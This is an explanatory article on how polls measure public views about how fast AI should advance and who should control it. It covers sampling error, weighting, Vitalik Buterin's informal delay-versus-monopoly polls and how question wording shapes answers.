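# Polls on how fast AI should advance and who should control it, and how the answers change after events

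## What pace and concentration mean, and what a poll can measure

Pollsters have been asking the public about artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of 1,872 survey questions from 218 studies, dating from 2014 to 2023. Most of the questions concern AI in general or one particular use of it, such as driving or medicine. Others ask whether AI should advance quickly or slowly, and whether a few bodies or many should control it. Putting these last two questions to a thousand people is easier than knowing what they meant by their answers, or how far the answers would hold if the question included a law or a price.

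### Pace and concentration

Pace is how fast developers make AI systems more capable. It differs from adoption, which is how fast people and firms start using AI products. Pew Research Center (2026) measured adoption when it found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, and that figure would be the same whether or not a far more capable model was about to appear. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives reasons why the lag between a capability and its spread could be long (mainly because of regulation) or short (because a capable enough system could install itself and train the staff).

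Respondents may not distinguish between how fast AI is developed and how fast it is adopted, and some poll questions combine the two. One question from 2023 offered the statement that "we should slow down the development and deployment" of AI. When Pew Research Center asked what type of AI first comes to mind, chatbots led with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction with 8%. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may be thinking of the next generation of models or of a chatbot recently introduced at work.

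Concentration is how few companies, governments or other bodies control the most capable AI. It can be high even when AI has many users and many sellers. One company can serve a billion people and still decide alone what the system will do, what it costs and who loses access, and hundreds of firms selling AI products may be reselling access to the same three models.

Pace and concentration can each be high or low, which gives four combinations.

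| | Few controllers | Many controllers |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | One company automates its own AI research, leaves its rivals behind within months and decides alone what to do with the result. | A dozen companies race one another and publish their models for anyone to download and modify. |
| **Slow** | Governments allow a single supervised project to train the most capable models, and the project stops for safety tests at each step. | Every developer, large or small, waits under the same limit on training, with no exemptions. |

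### Why people think the two trade off

Rivals give an AI developer a reason to hurry. Without them, that reason weakens, but the remaining developer holds a great deal of power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this trade-off for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A single project would reduce racing between Western companies. It would also remove the competitors with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct, have less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, and be closer to the US government. Forethought calls the question very unclear but tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

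Concentrating AI development in one project would not necessarily slow it down. Pooling all Western computing power could make development faster, and China might speed up in response. Competition can also push companies to outdo each other on safety.

Licensing is a milder measure in which the state lets only approved developers train the most powerful models. If approval is expensive, small developers drop out. Forethought mentions a version in which several projects survive, but each needs a central body's consent before it trains a significantly more capable system. That arrangement could count as having many controllers, because there are still several developers, or few, because one body holds a veto over all of them.

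Open release, by contrast, spreads control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, anyone with suitable hardware can run and change the model, and the developer can no longer withdraw it. But rivals can then build on the published model instead of starting from nothing, which shrinks the leader's advantage and gives it more reason to hurry. Publication also makes any dangerous ability available to everyone, so some people would rather hold a technology back for everybody or leave it with one owner. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, asked people to choose between those two options in informal online polls.

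The opposite view is that racing brings both speed and concentration. Training may become so expensive that only one or two firms can afford it, or the leading firm may use its AI to improve its AI and pull so far ahead that no one can catch up. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a rapid "intelligence explosion" in which the first project to build AGI determines what happens next for the world and chooses whether to share power. In its earlier note, Forethought responds to the cost argument by saying that rising costs point to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs, and antitrust law also discourages monopoly. Forethought takes the possibility of a runaway leader more seriously, and suggests countermeasures such as requiring the leader to sell rivals the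 weights of its older, weaker models.

This disagreement matters for anyone writing a poll question. If racing concentrates power, a respondent can consistently want AI to advance slowly and be widely held. A pollster who offers only "delay for everyone" or "monopoly now" has assumed a trade-off between speed and broad control.

### What a sample can show

*Survey Research Basics* quotes Groves's textbook definition of a survey as a systematic way of gathering information from a sample to describe in numbers the population it was drawn from. "Systematic" means that everyone gets the same questionnaire and that the pollster plans how to draw and weight the sample.

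Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from asking a sample and not everyone. Suppose half the population thinks AI is moving too fast, and a pollster questions 1,067 people picked at random. By luck of the draw the sample will seldom split exactly in half. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which for *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 1,067 comes to 3 percentage points. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains the figure this way: of 100 identical surveys, 95 should land within 3 points of the truth. Because *n* sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people. A subgroup of 160 within the same sample has a margin of 8 points. The gap between two options has roughly twice the margin of either one, so a 52–48 split on a forced choice (a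 question with no neutral answer) shows no clear winner at this sample size.

Real samples are never this clean, so pollsters correct them by weighting. Say that young adults make up 20% of the population but only 100 of 1,000 respondents. The pollster counts each of them twice and each of the other 900 about 0.89 times. This corrects the age balance, but the result is noisier because it depends more on those 100 people. The design effect is the factor by which weighting raises the variance. A standard approximation, *n* times the sum of the squared weights divided by the square of their sum, gives 1.11 here, which means the weighted sample of 1,000 is about as precise as an unweighted sample of 900.

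The same calculation can be run backwards to estimate a published poll's design effect from its stated margin of error. Pew Research Center's AI survey of February 2026 had 5,119 respondents and a stated margin of 1.6 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.4 points, so the implied design effect is close to 1.4 and the survey is as precise as a simple random sample of about 3,750. The Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,604 people around the start of June and gave a margin of 3.5 points, which implies a design effect of about 2 and an effective sample of fewer than 800.

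Where respondents come from matters at least as much as how many there are. A probability panel is a standing pool of respondents whom the pollster recruits by random selection from the whole population. Pew Research Center, for example, writes to a random sample of addresses from the Postal Service's file and invites the adult with the next birthday in each household (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Methodology*, 2026). An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, whom the pollster selects and weights to resemble the population. YouGov (2026) uses this kind of panel for its polls with *The Economist*.

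People who volunteer for polls may differ from everyone else in ways that weighting doesn't correct. Suppose 60% of a country wants AI to slow down, but opt-in panels attract keen users of technology, only 50% of whom want that. A sample of 1,000 panel members will give about 50%, and a sample of 100,000 will give about the same result with a much smaller margin of error. Weighting by age and education helps only if, within each age and education group, the people who join think like the people who don't. There is some evidence that views on AI differ with use. In a June and July 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 71% of people who don't use AI thought there was too little regulation of it, compared with 63% of heavy users.

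For this reason, Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* points out, a margin of error on an opt-in poll has to rest on modelling assumptions. For a probability sample, it follows from the mathematics of random selection, though probability panels still depend on weighting for much of their accuracy. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 87% of the invited panel members replied, but the response rate falls to 3% once Gottfried and colleagues account for everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Probability samples are also uncommon in studies of opinion on AI. Among the 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had the information, 18% used one, and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

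To find out whether opinion has moved, after an event such as the AI incidents of 2026 or simply over time, a pollster must ask the same question again. In a repeated cross-section a fresh sample answers at each date. In a panel survey the same people answer each time. (The word "panel" does double duty: a pollster can draw a new sample from a standing panel for every survey, and that is not a panel survey.)

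A panel survey, which asks the same people more than once, can detect smaller changes than separate samples of the same size. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's share for "too little" regulation went from 65% of 1,330 people in February and March to 68% of 1,320 in June and July. If these were two separate simple random samples, the margin on the change would be about 3.6 points, before any design effect, so the 3-point rise could be chance. Suppose instead that 1,000 people answer twice, and that 60 move to "too little" and 30 move away from it. The net change is again 3 points, but its margin is only about 1.9, because the 910 who didn't move add no noise. With two separate samples of 1,000, the margin would be about 4.1. The panel also shows that 9% of people changed their answer, which separate samples can't show. But people drop out of panels, and answering questions about AI in March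 may itself affect what someone thinks of it in July.

None of these margins accounts for errors from slanted questions, groups that pollsters couldn't reach or respondents who aren't fully truthful. Courtney Kennedy, then director of survey research at Pew Research Center, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020), because it was the only measure of uncertainty that pollsters gave people.

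### Attitudes, policies and choices with a price

"AI is moving too fast" is an attitude, a judgement about how things stand. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) put the share saying "too fast" at 71% in May. An attitude includes a judgement that an expectation does not. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51% thought AI development was moving faster than they had expected, but some of those people may have been pleased about it.

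"Pause it" is a policy preference. It names an action and usually implies someone with the power to carry it out. A trade-off question also states what the respondent would have to give up, such as money, time or a lead over a rival country.

Support for slowing AI tends to fall as questions become more specific. The clearest case is a July 2023 poll listed in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024). YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution. It found that 72% wanted to slow down the development and deployment of AI, 62% agreed that it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced research. The sponsor's leanings may well have raised all three figures, but they can't easily explain the differences between them. Neither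 can sampling, since the same people answered all three questions. At least 23% of the sample must have wanted a slowdown without backing the pause. Opposition also grew, from 12% who wanted AI developed and deployed more quickly to 25% who opposed the pause. The share taking neither side rose from 16% to 26%.

One reason for the drop is that "slow down" covers everything from an extra month of testing to a complete halt. People who want AI to slow down disagree once the pollster names a policy, and support falls as the policy gets stricter. In a Public First survey of March 2023, also on AI Impacts' list, 33% wanted to slow AI development, while 24% thought a ban on new AI research was a good idea and 48% a bad one. Another reason is that people who think AI is moving too fast may doubt that the US government could slow it down sensibly. Only 5% of the adults in Pew Research Center's survey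 had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 67% had not too much or none.

Policy questions can also leave out how the policy would affect concentration. In April 2023 Ipsos found 74% support for requiring AI developers to obtain licences or certifications. The question, as AI Impacts lists it, doesn't mention that licences could leave fewer developers in the field, so the result isn't evidence of support for concentration or opposition to it.

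Answers can also depend on the drawback a question mentions. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a poll in which only 12% supported a data centre that would add $50 to monthly energy prices. In questions about pace, the drawback American pollsters usually mention is losing ground to China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that Americans care strongly about keeping the country's competitive edge. America's New Majority Project, a political polling effort, asked the same people twice. After they had considered the threat of Chinese dominance, the share wanting AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%.

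Even so, 50% of them preferred limits. Other pollsters have also found support for caution when it might mean falling behind China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority in April supported stricter rules, even if the United States might lose its lead. When Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 chose careful development (Balara, 2025). Mentioning a drawback may eliminate a majority or barely reduce it, and pollsters can learn which only by asking about that drawback.

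A survey respondent who says they would accept losing the lead over China gives up nothing by saying so. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when they have to give something up. Stating the trade-off in the question reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people's opinions about AI are a poor guide to whether they will act on them, in daily life or in politics. The surveys in their database offer little evidence to check this, because 88% of the questions deal with what people know or believe about AI and 7% with what they do.

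## Asking people to choose between delay and monopoly

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin asked people on social media whether they would rather have a single body get advanced AI ten years before anyone else or have everyone wait ten years. Most voters preferred to wait, whichever body he named. These informal polls are a rare attempt to make people weigh the pace of AI against the concentration of control over it, and working out which conclusions they support helps in designing a better poll.

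### The polls of November 2023

Buterin ran nine polls, covering three kinds of monopolist (a corporation, a government and a multinational body) on each of three platforms, including Twitter. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. In the essay where he published the results, Buterin calls each poll small and gives no vote totals in the text. The two early commentaries discussed below repeat the nine-out-of-nine result, also without vote totals.

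He describes the question in two ways. Early in the essay it concerns any technology too dangerous to release to everyone, and people choose whether one body should monopolise it or the world should wait ten years. Later it concerns AI by name, and the monopolist gets a ten-year head start. The two versions could produce different answers, because voters who read that a technology is too dangerous to release have already been given part of the case for delay, while those who read only "AI" have to judge the danger themselves. Anyone repeating the polls would need the wording that voters saw, not either of his summaries.

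Buterin concluded that people don't trust any particular institution with the power to build superintelligent AI. He applied this to proposals for a multinational consortium to develop AGI on the world's behalf, which he thought could turn into a minimal world government. He also thought licensing schemes had met popular resistance because they restrict AI to fewer developers, and people don't want anyone to monopolise something so powerful. He wondered whether people might prefer a stricter policy that banned the most advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, and required developers to publish every model the ban didn't cover.

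The result surprised him, and he wasn't entirely happy with it. Elsewhere in the essay he points to a century of rising life expectancy and argues that delaying technology by even ten years would do great harm.

### What nine out of nine is worth

In his AI research newsletter, Clark (2023, *Import AI 351*) called the polls "extremely unscientific but probably high-signal". Nielsen (2023, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*) was less impressed. He pointed out that Buterin's Twitter followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so their opposition to centralised solutions is unsurprising.

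The main reason to take the polls seriously is that delay won all nine. If voters had no real preference, each poll would be equally likely to go either way. If the polls were also independent, the chance of delay winning all nine would be (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512.

But the polls weren't independent. Someone who followed Buterin on all three platforms could vote nine times, and a person who dislikes monopolies will probably vote the same way each time. If each platform had its own audience, but the same people voted on all three monopolists and always gave the same answer, the nine polls amount to three coin tosses, and the chance is 1 in 8. If the three audiences were also the same people, there was one toss and the chance is 1 in 2. The actual chance is somewhere between 1 in 2 and 1 in 512, and we can't narrow it down without knowing who voted.

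Even a probability of 1 in 512 would only show that the people who voted weren't evenly divided. If Buterin's followers lean clearly towards delay, delay will win all nine polls of them even when the general public is evenly split. Repeating the poll or enlarging an opt-in sample doesn't remove this bias.

Nielsen's objection is stronger for the question of who controls AI than for the question of pace. People drawn to money without a central bank probably dislike monopolies more than most. But people who follow a software developer for his views on technology may also like new technology more than most, which would make them harder to persuade to accept a ten-year delay. The Annenberg survey found a hint of this among heavy users of AI. The two biases push the result in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

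The essay later reached readers well beyond that audience. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin about it on its podcast, noted that both people who want to speed AI up and people who are frightened of it had praised the essay. The people who praised it weren't the sample for the polls.

Buterin changed the monopolist from a corporation to a government to a multinational body, and monopoly never won a majority. Voters who objected only to private profit would have given more support to the government or the multinational body, and those who objected only to the state would have favoured the corporation. At least among these voters, there seems to be a dislike of monopoly by any of the three.

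### Why people might choose delay

Because the options in Buterin's polls differ in both speed and control, the polls group together people who vote for delay for different reasons. One voter might fear AI and want to wait whoever was in charge of it. Another might welcome AI tomorrow if a hundred firms were making it, but vote for delay to keep one firm from having it alone. A law that let only a few licensed companies train powerful models, and made them go slowly, might please the first voter and infuriate the second.

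Voters may also interpret the timing differently. If the monopolist has a ten-year head start, everyone else gets AI in year ten, just as they would under the delay, so a voter who reads the options literally is only deciding whether somebody else has AI in the meantime. Another may assume that the monopolist would sell its services from the first year, so that monopoly means new medicines and software soon. A third may expect the head start to become permanent, a possibility that Buterin takes seriously.

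The delay option also leaves out who would enforce it. Making everyone wait ten years means stopping companies in every country and, as hardware gets cheaper, small groups as well. Buterin himself thinks stopping every small group would take a world government. A voter who chose delay to avoid concentrated power may have chosen a very powerful enforcer without realizing it.

### Separating speed from control

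A factorial experiment can separate the two motives. The pollster writes one scenario for each of the four combinations of pace and concentration and shows each respondent one at random. A scenario might read, "AI that can do most jobs as well as people arrives [next year / in ten years]. [One company controls it / Many companies and public bodies have it.] Would you find this acceptable or unacceptable?" Random assignment makes the four groups alike except for chance, so if their answers differ by more than chance allows, the words in brackets caused the difference.

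The table gives results for three imaginary countries. **All the numbers are invented.** In each country 2,000 people take part, 500 per scenario. The figures are the percentages of each group of 500 who find their scenario acceptable.

| | One controller, next year | Many controllers, next year | One controller, in ten years | Many controllers, in ten years | Average effect of delay | Average effect of spreading control |
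|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20 | 25 | 60 | 65 | +40 | +5 |
| Country B | 20 | 60 | 25 | 65 | +5 | +40 |
| Country C | 20 | 35 | 40 | 65 | +25 | +20 |

The pollster measures the effect of delay by comparing scenarios with the same controller but different dates. In country C, moving AI's arrival from next year to ten years from now raises acceptance from 20% to 40% if one company is in control and from 35% to 65% if many bodies are, an average gain of 25 points. The pollster measures the effect of control by keeping the date fixed. Spreading control adds 15 points if AI arrives next year and 25 points if it arrives in ten years, an average of 20.

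Buterin's polls are roughly a choice between one controller next year and many controllers in ten years. The gap between those options is 45 points in all three countries, which is the sum of the two average effects (40 + 5, 5 + 40 and 25 + 20), so a poll that offers only those two options can't show how much each effect contributes. Delay would probably win easily in all three countries in polls like Buterin's.

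The three countries would react very differently to the same law, though. Suppose a licensing scheme slows AI down by ten years and leaves a single company in the field. In country A, 60% of people would accept that outcome, but in country B only 25% would. So Buterin's claim that licensing is unpopular because people don't want a monopoly would be right about B but not A. His polls can't show which country his voters resemble. Ipsos found broad support for licensing, which fits A better, but it left concentration out of its question. Buterin's alternative, a ban on the most advanced research combined with open publication of everything else, might do well in both countries, mainly because of the ban in A and the publication in B.

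In country C, delay adds 10 points more when many bodies control AI than when one company does. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, and detecting it takes a larger sample than detecting an average effect. With 500 people per scenario, the margin of error in country C is about 4 points for either average effect and about 8 points for the interaction, before allowing for weighting. A design effect of 2 would raise the interaction's margin to more than 11 points, so the 10-point result could then be due to chance. A pollster who wants to measure the interaction should plan for two or three times as many respondents.

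The pollster should also name the controller, which matters just as much in polls that ask directly who should control AI. If the question says only "a government", respondents have to imagine one, and an American who thinks of Washington is answering a different question from one who thinks of Beijing. Suppose the pollster divides the 1,000 people in the one-controller scenarios among four named bodies. Each body then gets 250 respondents and a margin of error of about 6 points, and the difference between any two bodies has a margin of almost 9. The sample could show that people trust a UN agency much more than a particular company, but it couldn't rank four bodies with similar scores.

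Some respondents may not believe the scenario they are given. Buterin worries that a world with many powerful AI developers would be unstable, and Nielsen is "very skeptical" of it because the winner often takes most of the market in information industries. A respondent who thinks the same way may read "many companies have it" and expect only one company to have it a few years later. Pollsters can check this with a follow-up question about how many companies the respondent expects to be in control after ten years. If most people in the many-controllers groups answer "one or two", the experiment will understate how much they care about control.

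### How long a delay people would accept

Buterin's polls offered one length of delay, ten years. His voters might have accepted thirty, or they might have switched to monopoly at eleven.

Buterin's own answer depends on the length of the delay. In March 2026 he debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic, known online as Beff Jezos. Verdon speaks for effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which holds that technology should advance as fast as possible. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) includes a segment on whether to slow AI down. Coinlive, relaying a summary by the news site PANews, reports that Buterin doesn't oppose AGI but thinks it would be safer if it arrived in eight years than in four. One reason he gave is that computing power alone can't speed up approaches that account for people and their circumstances. He thought a four-year delay would be worthwhile but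 a four-hundred-year delay would be unacceptable. He also doubted that humanity can choose the eight-year path.

So Buterin would stop preferring delay at some point between four years and four hundred. A pollster can find the same point for a population by offering delays of different lengths. The simplest way is to split the sample at random into three groups and ask each to choose between the same monopoly and a different delay, of one, five or ten years. Suppose (these numbers are invented too) that 80% choose a one-year delay over the monopoly, 62% choose five years and 44% choose ten. If support falls steadily between five and ten years, by 3.6 points a year, it reaches 50% at about 8.3 years. With 400 people in each group, the margin of sampling error is about one year either way. If a majority still prefers a ten-year delay, as in Buterin's polls, the pollster needs to add a longer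 one, such as 25 years.

To measure how the length of the delay affects support for it, a pollster has to keep the monopolist's head start fixed. In Buterin's question both lasted ten years. Cutting both to one year would make the delay easier to accept but also make the monopoly less alarming, so support for delay could move either way. To test the effect of the head start's length, the pollster should hold the delay at five years and vary the head start in a separate set of groups.

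Another version asks each person two questions, so it needs fewer people for the same precision. Pollsters first ask everyone about a five-year delay, then ask about ten years if the person accepts and one year if they refuse. The two answers place each person in a range, such as "would accept five years but not ten". But the first number may influence the second answer. Someone who has just agreed to five years may find ten less shocking, or may feel that the pollster is haggling. Pollsters can measure this influence by starting different groups with different delays.

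### What people say and what they would give up

None of these designs makes respondents actually wait for anything. Economists have long compared stated preferences, the choices people say they would make, with choices that cost money. They might ask one group whether it would pay $20 to protect a wetland, and ask a similar group to actually pay the $20. More people usually say yes when the payment is hypothetical. The size of this difference, called hypothetical bias, varies a lot between experiments.

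People have several reasons to overstate what they would pay. Saying yes to a good cause is pleasant and costs nothing. Respondents may also hope that a high figure will persuade the authorities to act at someone else's expense. And many have no experience of paying for things like a wetland or a ten-year delay to AI.

Researchers have found ways to reduce the bias, though none removes it reliably. Pollsters can tell respondents, if it's true, that the results will go to people who will make a real decision. Respondents who believe their answer counts, and who know what they would have to pay, have less reason to exaggerate. Pollsters can also explain that people often say yes to things they wouldn't pay for, and ask respondents to answer as if they really had to pay. This works only on some people. A third method is to ask how sure respondents are and count only the confident answers. If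 60% choose delay but a third of them are unsure, the confident share is 40%, and the pollster should publish both figures.

Stating the cost of delay also helps. Buterin's question probably favoured delay, though nobody has tested this, because people can picture a company or government with too much power more easily than medicines that arrive ten years late or wages that grow more slowly. A pollster could add that delay would leave the average household $200, $500 or $1,000 a year worse off, and vary the amount at random. Economists don't know the true cost, but the pollster only needs to measure how quickly support for delay falls as the stated cost rises.

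The best check would be a real choice, but nobody can arrange a ten-year delay for a survey. Local votes on data centres come closer to a real choice than a survey does. According to Frances (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, and 28 of the measures would limit building through bans or moratoriums. A pollster who had questioned residents beforehand could compare their answers with the results. These measures can deprive a town of jobs and tax revenue, so people have a reason to think before they vote. But someone may vote against a data centre because of the noise or the electricity bill without having any view on how fast AI should advance.

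The votes prompted Buterin to argue for a slowdown. In a post on 8 November, as Frances reports, he disagreed with the strong emotional reaction against the movement to stop data centres. He said better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years, or probably sooner, what larger ones could do in two. The world would use the extra time to protect itself against cyberattacks and biological threats. Scientific research would lose less than a year for each year AI slowed down, because many things besides AI also limit the pace of research. Buterin concluded that slower growth in computing power "seems quite net good".

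This is compatible with Buterin's 2023 warning about the harm of a ten-year delay, since the delay he has in mind here is two years at most. It also shows that people can favour a slowdown for reasons other than the two in the factorial experiment. Buterin said he was making the case without any "doomer arguments", and he relied on the delay doing little harm and the time being useful. A respondent who reasons this way might accept two years and refuse ten, which only a ladder would reveal.

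### The trade-off since 2023

No later poll appears to have asked a national sample to choose between delay and monopoly, and Buterin doesn't appear to have repeated his own. The closest are American questions that ask people to weigh caution against keeping the lead over China, but in those the monopolist would be a foreign rival. A survey of AI researchers holds concentration fixed, so it can't show how they would weigh it against pace. Nobody knows how widely the general public shares the preference for delay over monopoly that Buterin's respondents expressed in 2023.

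Buterin's position has become harder to fit into two options. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (February 2026) quoted him as favouring "a positive direction" over "undifferentiated acceleration". He wants some technologies, especially defensive ones, to advance quickly even if the most powerful AI models advance slowly. People who agree with him can't express that view in a poll about "AI" as a whole. A pollster could ask separately about AI that finds security flaws so that companies can fix them, and about AI that does most human work without supervision.

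At the end of 2026, Vitalik Buterin criticised a proposal that combines monopoly with delay. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories get ahead of developers they trust less and then push for a worldwide halt. Buterin objected that such a closed race could concentrate decisions about advanced AI and make the laboratories suspicious of one another. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) presents his essay as a response to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and reports that Buterin doesn't want safety to depend on one laboratory's lead. He prefers open access to models, defences spread across many institutions, and international oversight.

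People who chose delay in 2023 could support or oppose Plan C. It is meant to bring about a halt, which would please those who fear AI, but one company or a small group has to win the race first. A pollster could add it to the factorial experiment as a fifth scenario: "One company gets far ahead of the others and uses its lead to stop AI development everywhere for ten years." The pollster could compare this with a scenario in which a treaty between governments imposes the same ten-year halt. If far more people accept the treaty, they care about who imposes the delay as well as the delay itself.

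## Wording a question about pace

Most pollsters ask about pace without asking about control. They nearly always find more people in favour of slowing AI than of speeding it up, but the size of the lead depends heavily on how they ask. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports that in January 2024, 47% of American adults leaned towards slower development and 24% towards faster. In May, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, found 83% for slower and 17% for faster. Public opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much in four months.

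Support for slow or careful development stayed high in 2025. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported a Harris poll from May in which 77% favored developing AI slowly, and Fox News (2025) found 80% in favor of careful development in December. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) covers a survey on whether anyone should build superhuman AI. The institute campaigns for a ban on such systems. The research firm that ran the survey published the details in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

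| Poll | Question and options | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 18–24 January 2024 | Some want to "speed up AI development", since "it will bring technology which makes our lives better and our economies richer". Others want to "slow down", since "it poses safety risks and could disrupt workers' livelihoods". Scale from 1 (speed up) to 7 (slow down). | 1,000 US adults from Verasight's panel | 47% slower (5 to 7), 29% in the middle (4), 24% faster (1 to 3) |
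| AI Policy Institute, 3 May 2024 | "When it comes to developments in artificial intelligence do you think progress should…" Two options: "Be going faster" or "Be going slower". | 1,053 people from web panels | 83% slower, 17% faster |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Companies should create AI slowly and "get it right the first time", even if that delays breakthroughs, or quickly, "even at the price of mistakes along the way" (as Axios describes the options). | Americans; article gives no sample size | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
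| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | The "top priority for U.S. policy on artificial intelligence development". Two options: "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" or "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States". | 1,001 registered voters from a voter file, 746 by phone and 255 online | 80% careful, 19% rapid, 1% don't know |
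| Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025 | Whether superhuman AI should be developed. Options included never, only after confirmation that it is safe and controllable, through normal business processes, and "as quickly as possible". | 2,000 US adults, contacted by text message and through a panel | 30% never, 34% only once safe, 5% as quickly as possible |

The AI Policy Institute's results sheet dates its poll to a day in May but doesn't give the year, which is almost certainly 2024. The group launched in August 2023, according to Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023), so May 2023 is too early. The pollster weighted the sample by votes in the 2020 election, which would be odd after the November 2024 election. Another question mentions chip restrictions that the Biden administration introduced "last year", and the administration tightened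 its restrictions in October 2023.

### Leaving out the middle

In Verasight's poll, 29% of respondents chose 4, the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Some of them may have wanted AI to continue at its present speed, some may have found both arguments convincing, and some may not have known. The AI Policy Institute offered people with any of these views only two answers, "faster" and "slower".

Many respondents who weren't mainly concerned about AI seem to have chosen "slower". Earlier in the same survey, 58% said they were more concerned than excited about AI, 26% were neutral and 17% were excited. If 83% then chose "slower", at least about a quarter of the sample must have done so without having called themselves concerned.

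The lack of a middle option can explain only part of the gap. If Verasight had forced its middle group to choose and all of them had chosen "slower", its figure would have risen from 47% to 76%, still short of 83%. If they had split in the same proportions as everyone else, it would have risen to only 66%. The rest of the gap could come from the arguments Verasight gave for each side, differences between the panels or a real change in opinion.

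Earlier questions in the poll could also have influenced the answers. Before asking about pace, the AI Policy Institute asked people whether it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly, whether they felt afraid of AI and whether they distrusted technology executives to regulate themselves. People who have just thought about fear and untrustworthy executives may be more likely to say "slower".

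Many people choose a neutral answer when pollsters offer one. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 2.5% thought it was too slow, 30% thought the pace was fine, and 19% were uncertain. The AIMS question has an advantage over Verasight's scale because it separates people who are content with the pace from those who don't know.

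### Describing one side more kindly

In January 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,264 voters whether to go slowly and "deliberately" with AI development or to speed it up. AI Policy Institute's *Voters Support NYT's Lawsuit vs. OpenAI* reports that 77% chose going slowly and 8% chose speeding up. That is almost ten to one, compared with two to one in Verasight's survey. The two samples differ, but the surveys were taken three weeks apart in the same month, so no event can account for much of the gap.

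The word "deliberately" probably helped the slow option by making slowness sound good, whereas Verasight told respondents what they might gain from speed. The wording of the Axios Harris poll favored slowness more strongly, since it paired going slowly with getting AI right and going fast with making mistakes. It did mention one drawback of going slowly, that breakthroughs would arrive later. But the poll had no suitable answer for respondents who thought faster development would also be safer, perhaps because AI could help find its own faults.

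Fox News asked voters to choose between "careful" and "rapid", which aren't opposites. A voter might want strict safety tests and also want companies to work as fast as those tests allow. Yet in its write-up, Fox News described women, Democrats and voters under 30 as more likely to support "a slower pace". The poll measured how many voters put care first, and some of them may not have wanted to slow AI down.

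A slanted question can still be useful for comparing groups given the same wording. In the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers preferred the slow option, compared with 77% of Generation X, 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z. If the slant added about ten points to every group, boomers would still be much more cautious than millennials. The comparison would be misleading only if the wording affected some generations more than others.

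A pollster can't avoid the problem by leaving AI undescribed, because respondents will then supply their own idea of it, often a chatbot. Bryson Gillette described superhuman AI at length before asking about it. The description included scientific discoveries and better management of global shipping, but also planning that could "outmaneuver human organizations". Bryson Gillette also told respondents that many researchers expect rapid progress from expert-level to superhuman AI, and that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. Respondents then rated the reasons for and against building it, including human extinction. If they did this before saying whether anyone should build superhuman AI, as the order of the report suggests, their answers show what people think after several minutes on the subject, and voters who have never spent that long on it might answer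 differently.

### Slowing what, and by how much

Questions about "AI" can concern its use or its development. Pew Research Center (2025) asks Americans how they feel about "the increased use" of AI in daily life, and in August 2024, 51% were more concerned than excited. Verasight and Fox News asked about development, while the AI Policy Institute asked about "progress", which could mean either. None of these pollsters compared the two wordings, so the size of the wording's effect on answers is unknown. A pollster could measure it by asking a random half of the sample whether AI development should slow down and the other half whether the spread of AI products should slow down.

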